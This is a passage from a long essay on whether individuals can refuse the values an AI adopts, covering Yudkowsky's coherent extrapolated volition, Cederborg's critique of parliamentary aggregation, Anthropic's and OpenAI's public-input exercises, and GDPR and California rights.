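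Yudkowsky answered that the AI must never force an agreement. If it found none, it should shut down safely so that the programmers could think again. Hibbard replied that this wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He preferred a system that keeps interacting with people and learns what makes them happy in the long run, rather than one that computes humanity's will in advance. He was a little unfair to describe CEV as a final verdict, since Yudkowsky expected humanity to replace the first dynamic. An AI like Hibbard's could at least detect that Ruth was unhappy with what it had done, but it would add her unhappiness to everyone else's feelings, so she would still have no right to refuse.

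### Who can say stop

In everyday life, Yudkowsky thought a person's refusal should usually be final. If Fred has heard his friend's argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of meddling. He thought a superintelligent AI needed different precautions. Giving Fred an AI that warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it would, in his view, be little better than murder. Under CEV, a person's present decision counts for something, but a prediction that she would bitterly regret the decision can outweigh it.

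Ruth would not have to agree with the result. Unlike Rousseau, who told outvoted citizens that they had been mistaken, Yudkowsky said that CEV has no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He hoped people would go on thinking for themselves and take over by direct vote once they were wise enough. Until then, Ruth's disagreement would not affect what the AI did, so she would lack what Enoch calls sovereignty, however well the AI had predicted what a wiser Ruth would want.

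The calculation might not include her wiser self as a separate person anyway. Yudkowsky thought the AI might predict the population's wishes statistically, without working out any one person's view in detail. It might conclude, for example, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a part, but he guessed that CEV could work without this.

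The best known of several remaining safeguards is the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the finished theory would require one. The judge would have a hard job, because even a good future is bound to contain things that horrify us. For example, an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been glad about the end of slavery and appalled by interracial marriage.

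The programmers could also switch off a running CEV at any point before the final launch, but Yudkowsky told them never to adjust it to suit themselves, because that would amount to taking over the world: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If they disliked a result, they could try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, up to about three in total. Choosing among three results gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he thought that searching through many more would be a kind of gerrymandering.

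Finally, he guessed that humanity would give the successor system a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound all later systems even if people changed their minds. He wouldn't write it himself, saying that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong. A bill of rights is probably the safeguard that would help Ruth most, but she would get it only if the extrapolated majority granted it, and only after the decision she most needed protection from.

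Ordinary individuals control none of these safeguards. The Last Judge and the programmers can veto the project for everyone, but nobody has a right to opt out individually. They would also be under pressure to approve a flawed result. Yudkowsky believed that humanity would probably perish if a careless project built a superintelligence first, so a judge who saw 20% of people losing their rights might still approve the result to save the other 80%.

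### The contributors' check

Arbital now describes CEV as a goal for a later AI, after a simpler one has carried out a limited task that removes the immediate danger. Arbital still includes the single human judge as a possibility, and suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so the programmers learn nothing they could use to steer the next attempt.

It also offers a new response to the fear that most people are "selfish bastards". In its example, 90% of extrapolated humanity would happily allow people to create and enslave artificial persons.

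1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out their CEV.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. They can approve or reject everyone's CEV but not edit it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, this time leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
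4. The extrapolated contributors vote on this second version. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

The third step is somewhat fair, since people who would happily disregard others can hardly complain when others disregard them. But the people who built the AI are the ones who get to check the result. The entry justifies this on the grounds that their own power "may not be used against us" and that fairness doesn't oblige them to run something they would regret having built. Ruth could make much the same argument about her own life, but she gets no vote on whether the result is too horrible to allow because she contributed nothing to the project. In 2004 Yudkowsky had said that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. They still don't get a larger vote in the main extrapolation, but voting on whether to accept the result gives them a lot of influence.

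Under the entry's proposal, people who have no power to object, such as young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, must be included, because leaving them out would be a nasty way to treat people who will have to live in the resulting future. A commenter on the page objects that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the commenter argues, it might be more natural to give each person enough influence that nobody has a reason to defect. Ruth's influence would then depend on how much trouble she could cause, though.

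If votes are weighted equally, each person has one extrapolated vote among billions. Her vote counts the same as a stranger's, whether the AI is deciding how to treat her or how to treat the stranger.

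## The case for individual influence over preferences about oneself, 2023 to 2025

How an AI treats a person matters far more to that person than to almost anyone else. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg, who writes on LessWrong, argued that an AI that takes its goals from billions of people should give each person real influence over the preferences it adopts about that person. He reached this view after finding a flaw in the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Arbital had suggested as a way to protect minorities with strong feelings.

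### From a parliament of theories to a parliament of people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the parliament in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) as a way for one person to decide what to do when she doesn't know which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. If she gives utilitarianism a 10% chance and egoism 90%, she might live selfishly but donate some of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on other matters to get those donations.

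Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to trade. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the parliament always takes the option with the most votes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, would instead use an actual lottery with those odds, partly because it resists the tyranny of the majority.

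The lottery sets the negotiation baseline, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. Without a deal, each delegate votes for her own favourite, and each favourite's chance of winning equals its share of the delegates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call this the random dictator point. They explain that a deal must leave every party at least as well off as the baseline, and that a party with little to gain from a deal has a strong bargaining position. Other possible baselines include doing nothing, or giving every theory its worst available result. Since theories don't literally bargain, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they disagreed, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing a baseline that gives satisfactory answers.

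In Arbital's version, each delegate instead represents what one person would want after extrapolation. Suppose 55 of the town's residents want a chummy AI for everyone and 45 want a formal one. The 55 could ignore the rest in a majority vote, but in the parliament they act as if a lottery gave them a 45% chance of losing, so they would probably offer a compromise, such as a formal AI for anyone who prefers it.

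### How 1% could take everything

A problem arises when some people want to hurt others. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that it would be surprising if one of the moral theories a person half believes called for hurting the others, but many people have believed that heretics deserve eternal torture. A delegate with such a wish can offer to give it up, and the other delegates will make concessions in return.

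Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, who value that result at −100. The other 99% want a result worth +1 to each. For the 99%, the baseline is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, while getting nothing is worth 0. They would therefore give up everything to avoid the baseline, which lets the 1% take the whole future.

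The more harm the 1% want to do, the more they can ask for.

| Value of the 1%'s favourite result to everyone else | Value of the baseline to the 99% | The most the 99% would give up |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | 11% of their good result |
| −50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| −100 | −0.01 | All of it |
| −1,000,000 | −9,999.01 | All of it, and they would accept serious harm too |

How much the 99% lose depends on the bargaining rule, but in the last row they would even vote for a result worth −5,000 to them. Similarly, in Cederborg's original example, fanatics want an AI to punish all heretics as severely as it can, but will settle for a lesser punishment if most of the heretics vote for it. The heretics agree, and the lesser punishment can be horrific as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

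Under Bostrom's trick, the AI never holds the lottery, and the fanatics would lose a real vote by 99 to 1. The majority therefore makes concessions to avoid a win by the fanatics that could not happen.

The fanatics can also be secular. In the comments on his 2023 post, Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff sounds just like him, but once Jeff learns that well-informed people would still choose to eat meat, he wants them punished. The parliament would give Jeff far more power than a large number of Todds, even though Arbital had recommended the parliament as a way for people like Todd to protect animals. Another commenter noted that the problem can also arise without eternal torture, and gave the example of five people, one of them a sadist, choosing between cake and spanking. If the other four value the cake at 1 and a spanking at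 −5, their baseline is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so they would give up all the cake to avoid the spanking.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection, writing on Arbital that it was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to build coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he thought was probably a bad project for unenhanced humans anyway.

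His figures depend on the assumptions that fanatics are fairly common and that hell is much worse than heaven is good. A commenter on the 2023 post doubted both, arguing that true fanatics are rare, that probably nobody would still be one after extrapolation, and that minds designed for happiness might be able to enjoy life about as intensely as they could suffer. If the fanatics' result were worth only −1 to everyone else, the 99% would give up at most 2% of what they wanted. If one person in a million were a fanatic, hell would have to be about a million times as bad as heaven is good before the fanatic could take everything.

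Cederborg replied that in any population, the parliament gives the largest bonus to whoever most wants to hurt others. That is true, though the bonus could be small. Relying on it being small still seems unwise, because nobody knows what extrapolated people would want or how much harm a superintelligence could devise.

### Repairs that fail in other ways

Dropping the lottery would remove the fanatics' advantage, but then a majority that agrees about everything could do whatever it liked. Cederborg imagines that 51% of people think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Many voting rules always pick the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if there is one. An AI that followed any of these rules would hurt the 49%, however little the 51% cared. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares about persecuting people won't risk a civil war over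 it, but a powerful enough AI would remove that risk.

A designer could instead add up how strongly people feel, after rescaling everyone's scores so that they vary equally across the options. Cederborg's counterexample is Bob, who gives the top score to one option and the bottom score to all the others. Suppose there are a million options, and an ordinary person finds half of them good and half bad. After rescaling, her good options score 2 points more than her bad ones, while Bob's favourite scores about 1,000 points more than the rest, so Bob counts as much as 500 people. His weight grows with the square root of the number of options, so with about 260 billion billion options he could outvote eight billion people. Tossing 68 coins has more possible outcomes than that, and an AI that could rearrange the world would have vastly more options to choose from.

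Another proposed fix keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for options that improve things for everyone. This rules out torturing heretics. Cederborg objects that it also rules out every other option, because among billions of people any action, even doing nothing, will make things worse for someone. For example, a fanatic who believes that leaving heretics unpunished is an abomination is worse off, by his own standards, if an AI leaves them alone.

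The claim about doing nothing depends on what the AI's actions are compared with. If the baseline is today's world, leaving that world exactly as it is makes nobody worse off. But an AI that could do almost nothing else would be of little use, and it would protect today's arrangements, as a universal veto does. A designer could make many actions acceptable by considering only how each person's own life goes and ignoring the fanatic's outrage. But she would first have to decide which wishes about other people count, and Cederborg thinks that decision matters most.

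One commenter on the 2023 post suggested a form of exit in which no outcome may include anyone who doesn't consent to being in it. Cederborg replied that the fanatics' punishment could go ahead even if the heretics were gone, since it works partly by tormenting newly created minds that the heretics care about. His reply seems incomplete, because those minds could also refuse to be there. A worse problem with the suggestion is that the commenter guaranteed exit by always allowing suicide, which leaves people no better off than Hume's passenger at sea.

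### What Steve needs

Cederborg thinks these proposals all share one fault, which he explains from the position of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the project. A very clever AI will be good at getting what it wants for Steve and at getting round any constraints on how it does so. Steve's main concern is therefore what the AI will want for him. Under every proposal above, that depends on billions of other people, some of whom may hate him, so he has no particular reason to expect that the AI will want to help him. This is a problem even if Steve is entirely unselfish, because an AI that wanted to hurt him could target whatever he cares about.

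Cederborg calls the missing feature Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI). A design has it if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. He considers it necessary for safety but far from sufficient. Steve gets no special treatment, since everyone has the same influence over preferences about themselves. SPADI also goes further than Sen's remedy for nosy preferences, because it gives influence to the person those preferences are about, while Sen relied on the people who held them to ask society to ignore them.

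Cederborg then argues that no AI that does what a group wants can have SPADI:

1. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else, in a group of billions, wants him to become someone who doesn't.
2. The AI can change Dave without side effects. Everyone feels equally strongly, everyone agrees that the group's will is to stop the knuckle-cracking, and nobody has any preference about autonomy.
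3. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave.
4. An AI with SPADI will leave him alone, because he doesn't want to change.
5. No AI can do both, so no AI that does what a group wants has SPADI. That includes every version of CEV.

The argument is valid, but step 4 holds only if "meaningful influence" means decisive influence. If an AI gave Dave's wish about his own knuckles a million times the weight of anyone else's, most people would say he had meaningful influence, but several billion people who wanted the opposite would still outweigh him. Requiring decisive influence makes SPADI much closer to a protected sphere than its name suggests.

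The third step also assumes that a group can want something that one of its members opposes. A group that decided everything unanimously would leave Dave alone. Cederborg can point out that everyone in his example, including Dave, agrees on what the group wants. This reply works for the example, but the conclusion then applies only to AIs that would follow a group's will even when one member objects.

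He supports the argument by comparing a group and its members to a person and his cells. Gregg might want to upload his mind to a computer and not care if his cells died. Nobody would take this as proof that the AI had misunderstood Gregg, because what is good for a person can be bad for his cells. Similarly, what a group wants can be bad for its members. A group of billions also doesn't want anything until somebody chooses a rule for settling its members' disagreements, and the members disagree about the rule too. Different rules give the group completely different wishes, since some rules let Bob decide for everyone and others let a 51% majority decide.

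This is a good reply to the claim that protecting Steve would distort humanity's true will, because no such will exists until someone picks a rule. It shows only that Steve can't rely on the group to object if a rule treats him badly, not that every rule would.

### A filter for preferences about other people

In a 2023 post, Cederborg suggested a way to give people this influence. A modified parliament would take a preference about Steve into account only if it expressed concern for his well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI using it. The same rule would apply to preferences about everyone else in the group. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics would no longer count, so nobody would have to make concessions to them to prevent the punishment.

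In Ruth's town, the filter would work roughly like this.

| Preference | Does it show concern for the person it is about? | Would that person approve? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fanatic wants the AI to punish Dan for his beliefs | No | No | No |
| Dan wants Ruth to use companion mode because it would amuse him | No | No | No |
| Ruth wants Dan's companion mode off because she worries about him | Yes | No | Yes |
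| Nadia wants the AI to report her former husband's threats | No, she fears for herself | No | Not if it is about him |
| Ruth wants an operator watching the power grid | Perhaps, for all 100 residents | Some would and some wouldn't | Unclear |

Ruth's wish about Dan counts because meeting either condition is enough, so the filter excludes malice but not well-meant meddling. If billions of people thought that knuckle-cracking was bad for Dave, their wishes would pass the filter and they could outvote him. As worded, the filter doesn't guarantee SPADI. Someone also has to judge what counts as concern, since an inquisitor might sincerely believe that torture saves souls. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of the terms, which would probably exclude the inquisitor but not Ruth.

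Keeping only the second condition would protect adults better but would be risky for infants, since their parents' wishes for them would count only if the infants would approve. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about extrapolating an infant's volition separately. The phrase "would approve" also lets the AI predict Steve's answer instead of asking him. As Enoch argued, predicting his answer doesn't give Steve the final say.

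Deciding whom a preference is about is harder still. Nadia's wish concerns both her own safety and what the AI does to her former husband. If it counts as a preference about him, he can have it ignored. If it counts as a preference about her, a fanatic could likewise claim a preference about himself by saying that he only wants to live in a world without heresy. The filter also protects only the people whose wishes the AI combines, so it might not block a sadist's request that the AI create new minds and hurt them.

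Cederborg acknowledges in the later comments that it will often be unclear whether a design has SPADI, and that having it wouldn't prove a design safe. He thinks the idea is useful mainly for rejecting designs that clearly lack it, such as the parliamentary version of CEV. That use is modest but reasonable, because Steve clearly has no protection in a parliament where fanatics can bargain with his torture, even if the cases about Nadia are hard.

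### Could a group choose the boundaries itself?

In a forum exchange with Cederborg, another member replied that humanity's volition need not put the group's values before each individual's. It could include boundaries within which each person or small group has more influence, as with private property, homes and countries. A single goal can include different outcomes for different people. On this view, CEV could leave Dave's knuckles alone because humanity wanted it to.

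Cederborg's example excludes this possibility by assuming that nobody has a preference about autonomy. Real people often do, so a real humanity might well choose such boundaries. Cederborg answers that an AI whose first procedure gives individuals this influence is no longer doing what a group wants and isn't a version of CEV. Two designs can act alike in some cases and still be different. For example, if everyone cared only about cheesecake, an AI with SPADI would make as much cheesecake as an AI designed only to make cheesecake.

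Some of this dispute is about what "something like CEV" means. The other member used the phrase for any provisional answer to the question CEV tries to answer, and thought an AI should never pursue such an answer too hard while people were still improving it. Cederborg meant an AI that carries out humanity's will, and thought no amount of improvement would fix that idea.

Whether the group draws a boundary or the first procedure includes it matters when most people oppose that boundary. The group can move a boundary it drew, but if the boundary is part of the first procedure, Dave keeps his knuckles whatever everyone else thinks. Yudkowsky, in arguing for a collective start, treats that permanence as a danger, but for Dave it is the reason to have the boundary.

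Very few people have tested these arguments. They appear in forum posts and comments, and much of the writing consists of Cederborg answering one reader at a time. In the discussion of his 2025 post, he wrote that nobody in the world was working full-time on this kind of analysis. Yudkowsky's concession covers the random-dictator baseline and doesn't mention SPADI. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the objection to the baseline, so that objection is well supported, but the case for SPADI has had much less scrutiny.

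One reader in that discussion thought developers were far more likely to build AI that follows instructions, and that researchers should look for flaws in that plan first. Cederborg answered that people might later use such an AI to build one that takes its goals from everybody, the order Arbital suggests for CEV.

### When the decision is about everyone

SPADI would help Ruth most with decisions that each resident can make separately. It would also let her stop an AI from adopting her neighbours' wishes about her tastes. If they wanted her to enjoy a chummy AI, an AI that adopted their wish could try to change her tastes without touching her settings, so control over her settings might not protect her.

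The power grid is different, because people's wishes about it mostly concern bills and blackouts. If these wishes don't count as preferences about Ruth, SPADI adds nothing to her one vote. If they count as preferences about everyone they affect, she can have the AI ignore her neighbours' wish to run the grid unattended, and they can have it ignore her wish for an operator. The AI would then have no wishes left to follow, but it would still have to run the grid with or without an operator.

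The town would therefore still need a rule for combining preferences about shared matters. Bostrom's parliament might work quite well for this, provided that a filter had already removed preferences for hurting people. If 25 residents feared an unattended grid and 75 wanted one, the 75 would bargain as if they had a 25% chance of losing, and might agree to run the grid under supervision for two winters first.

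## What people can refuse in public-input exercises and AI products, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and in 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries which chatbot answers they preferred. Neither company gave participants or later users a right to refuse the result. What users can refuse today depends mostly on which settings the companies choose to offer.

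### A constitution by public vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant.

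Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 95% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with scored 0.76 and was included, while one with 90% and 80% agreement scored 0.72 and was left out.

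A statement could qualify only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it. A little over a quarter of either group could therefore keep a statement out by disagreeing or passing, which gave minorities much more power than they have under majority rule. But keeping a principle out of the document couldn't stop the model from behaving that way for some other reason, and no one could block a statement alone.

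More than half of the statements did not get enough support. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the exercise, lists some that had little support anywhere, such as "AI should not give advice". A vote seems the wrong way to settle that one, because a chatbot can stop giving advice to a person who doesn't want it without affecting anyone else.

Participants also voted on whether the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had supplied both statements as examples to start the discussion, and neither won enough agreement across the two groups to be included. The final 75 principles include one favouring the response that most respects human autonomy and another favouring the response that most encourages the common good. The constitution doesn't settle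 which comes first when the two conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

The participants also didn't vote on the rule that worries Ruth most, that the AI should report illegal activity. Someone proposed it in 2023, but the moderators removed the statement for the sensible reason that chatbots at the time couldn't report anything.

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The two did equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It matched the survey answers of every American political group two to three percentage points less well than Anthropic's model did. The public had asked for an impartial AI, and Huang and colleagues think the match was weaker because the public's model more often declined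 to give an opinion.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo, presents the public's model as a separate experiment and says that the version of Claude people used followed the company's own constitution. Later users had no say in the exercise, but it also gave them little to refuse. The exercise shows that a company can train a model on principles the public chose, but it couldn't test whether people who disliked those principles would accept them.

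### The public's answers and OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) concerned the rules for its real products. These rules are in the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, but participants didn't read it. They each reviewed 5 to 20 delicate prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

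A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may not be due to the Spec, because OpenAI had also trained the model on human preferences. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, partly by reading people's explanations and partly by having a model suggest new wording. OpenAI's staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They did not ask participants whether the proposals captured their meaning. The participants were advisers and could not veto a change or appeal a rejection.

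OpenAI also said it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules that stood higher in its order of authority, the highest of which no user can switch off. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, which users can often change themselves, and the least over rules they can't change. This makes sense for rules about bombs, but the public should have more influence over other shared rules than over defaults, because a vote matters most to people who can't opt out.

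According to a summary by LLMBase, OpenAI did not adopt two changes the public wanted. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people and postponed a decision to allow erotica for consenting adults. A campaign could use tailored political content to manipulate millions of voters, even though it may look like a private matter between a user and her chatbot. OpenAI pointed out that participants had judged single answers and hadn't been asked to consider persuasion on that scale.

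Erotica seems easier to leave to individual adults, and in October 2025 OpenAI said it would do so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered critics by saying OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". By March 2026 the company had backed out. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), one analyst described growing public pressure over child safety and mental health, while another saw a business decision by a company that didn't want to worry investors.

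OpenAI postponed this content, promised it and then withdrew it, and the survey gave the adults who wanted it no standing to object at any stage. OpenAI had a fair reason not to treat the survey as final, because participants had ranked erotic answers without weighing the risks to children or of emotional dependence. But it could have explained those risks and asked them again.

### What people disagree about

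The 2023 exercise found a lot of agreement, with a median score of 0.70 across all statements. This probably reflects the statements as much as the people, since hardly anyone will vote against an AI that is respectful or honest. Huang and colleagues also accept that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

People's answers vary more when they have to write their own principles. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked to instruct an AI in a few sentences. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it, and no other value reached 25%. Some who asked for truthfulness wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and others wanted to hear unpopular views. The answers were brief and unprepared, so someone who didn't mention a value might still want it. The human coders agreed only moderately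 about which values an answer contained.

Many respondents distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if someone asks. A vote between two answers can't record this distinction, even though making it would resolve many disagreements. For example, a person who dislikes swearing may be happy for other people's chatbots to swear on request.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that keeps more of the disagreement. It uses criteria that the 2025 participants had rated from −10 to 10, including some they had written themselves. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. When scoring an answer, it weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 2 × 5, or 10. One person who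 writes her own criterion and rates it 10 gives it the same weight.

The core version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" but doesn't say what those beliefs are. Under the core criteria, a good answer has a neutral tone and also affirms same-sex relationships as morally equal to others. The crowd chose these criteria in advance, and they apply even if the parent's religion teaches otherwise.

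Hitzig and colleagues offer CoVal as a measuring tool and don't claim that it gives the correct answer. When they tested it on new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring one in a little over 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. People therefore disagreed with the scores in nearly four in ten comparisons, which is a lot of disagreement to overrule on questions that could have different answers for different users.

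### Who can change what

OpenAI leaves some of these disagreements to its users. It offers personalities and custom instructions because, it says, no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, then rules that OpenAI can vary between products or for different ages, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. Guidelines come last, and even an implicit request can override them, as when a user who asks for a realistic pirate is taken to be asking for swearing too.

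Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has a similar hierarchy. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it within the limits operators allow.

| Who can change it | Claude | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Swearing, harsher feedback, and whether it suggests professional help when there is no sign of danger | Tone, length, format and point of view |
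| The business that builds the product | Its name and persona, the subjects it covers, and how much users may change | The same defaults, and whether users may change them |
| Only the AI company | The constitution itself | Rules that vary by product or by the user's age, and the Spec itself |
| Nobody during a conversation | A short list of absolute limits, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people | Root rules, mostly against catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law |

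According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users can change how truthful and objective its models' answers are, but only by asking explicitly. This seems a good rule for a protected sphere, because users can ask for something comforting without the model guessing that they would prefer it.

Because the town is the customer, either company's rules would let it set one chummy tone for all 100 residents and stop Ruth from changing it. OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That argument assumes users can leave. It fails in a town with one AI because residents have no alternative, just as Hume's passenger couldn't refuse the captain because he couldn't leave the ship.

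Anthropic and OpenAI both protect users against the businesses that build products on their models. Such a business, called an operator, may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and it should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. OpenAI promises users of its own products that they can learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages other businesses to do the same but doesn't require it.

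These protections would keep the town from deceiving Ruth, but they wouldn't give her the tone she prefers. They also do little for Nadia's former husband, or for anyone else the AI discusses but doesn't serve, because settings are for users and many of the people a model affects don't use it.

Users can contest a model's behaviour, but they aren't guaranteed an answer. OpenAI publishes its Spec partly so that people can tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake. A complaint about intended behaviour is a request for a new rule, and OpenAI's staff approve the final wording. They have made many changes after public criticism. They updated the Spec again on August 18, 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers relationships with teenagers, false premises and a model's limits, but doesn't mention a new public survey.

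### Keeping your data out

Many people who dislike an AI's values will find it easiest to refuse the use of their chats for training. ChatGPT and the consumer versions of Claude both have a setting for this, but it doesn't change the model they use.

If many like-minded people use that setting, they can make the result worse for themselves. Suppose 40 residents want a reserved AI that asks few personal questions and 60 want a chatty one. The first group probably cares more about privacy, so suppose 20 of them withhold their data, but only 6 of the second group do. The developer then has data from 20 people who want a reserved AI and 54 who want a chatty one. Although nobody has changed their mind, the first group's share of the data has fallen from 40% to 27%.

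A developer could correct for this by asking people who opt out a few questions, separately from their chats, about how they want the AI to behave. Ruth could then withhold her conversations and still have a say.

### The nearest legal rights

Article 21 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people object when a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" to process their personal data. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. In 2025 Meta began training its AI on the public posts of adults in the European Union, and a court in Cologne refused to stop the training. Meta offered a form for objecting, which let people keep their own posts out of the training but gave them no say over how Meta's assistant would answer them.

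Article 22 of the same regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can still make them if they are necessary for a contract, a law allows them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

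If the town were in Europe and its AI fined Ruth for her bonfire without any human involvement, she might be able to use Article 22. If the AI only reported her to a police officer, who then decided what to do, she probably couldn't, unless the officer nearly always followed the AI's recommendation. She couldn't use it in either case to challenge the judgment built into the AI that bonfires are worth reporting.

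The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They would clarify that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, give people an unconditional right to object to that use, and reword Article 22, which covers automated decisions. These rights would apply to people's data and the decisions made about them, but not to a model's values.

California's rules on automated decisions took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules apply when a business uses personal information and software to replace, or largely replace, human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. People can opt out, with some exceptions. For example, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.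 The rules don't cover public bodies such as towns.

Someone who opts out of an automated loan decision gets a different decision maker, who may apply the same standards. Data rights and decision rights both depend on there being information about an identifiable person or a decision about her. A model's general tendency to be chummy, or to favor caution over frankness, is neither, even though it affects the people who use the model.

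The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. A legislature could similarly require AI companies to offer a plain style or a choice of defaults. That would work for decisions each user can make separately, but not for shared ones, such as those about the power grid.

### Choosing who counts

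A public vote gives people little protection if its organiser can choose who takes part. The organisers of the 2023 exercise invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. They had a good reason, since people in an earlier trial had been confused and submitted nonsense. But a survey that March found that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the screening probably excluded at least two adults in five. Even if those people never use a chatbot, they could lose a job to one or be the subject of its reports.

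An organiser could get the result she wanted by choosing the screening questions or by adding voters. If the town let AI agents vote on behalf of their owners, whoever ran the most agents might win.

The analyst could change the result by regrouping people, without adding or removing anyone. Suppose 80 residents form one group, 95% of whom support a rule, and the other 20 form a second group, 40% of whom support it. The 2023 scoring method multiplies the two rates, so the rule gets 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38, and fails badly. If the analyst treats all 100 residents as one group, 84 of them support the rule, so it gets 0.84 and passes easily. Splitting people into more groups can lower the score. A rule with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but only 0.59 with five.

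Nothing suggests that Anthropic or its partner did this. They used Polis's standard method to find the groups, and they published the data and code so others could try different choices. Organisers could go further and set the screening questions, grouping method and cut-off before anyone votes. Yudkowsky similarly warned programmers working on CEV against trying one definition of humanity's will after another until they liked the answer.

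The deliberative council that Bachmann and colleagues suggest for weighting groups would face the same choice. In the town, the 20 residents who mostly oppose the rule could stop it if the council counted them as a group, but not if it counted them as 20 people out of 100.

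## Blocking power for minorities, from Moulin in 1981 to collective consent in 2026

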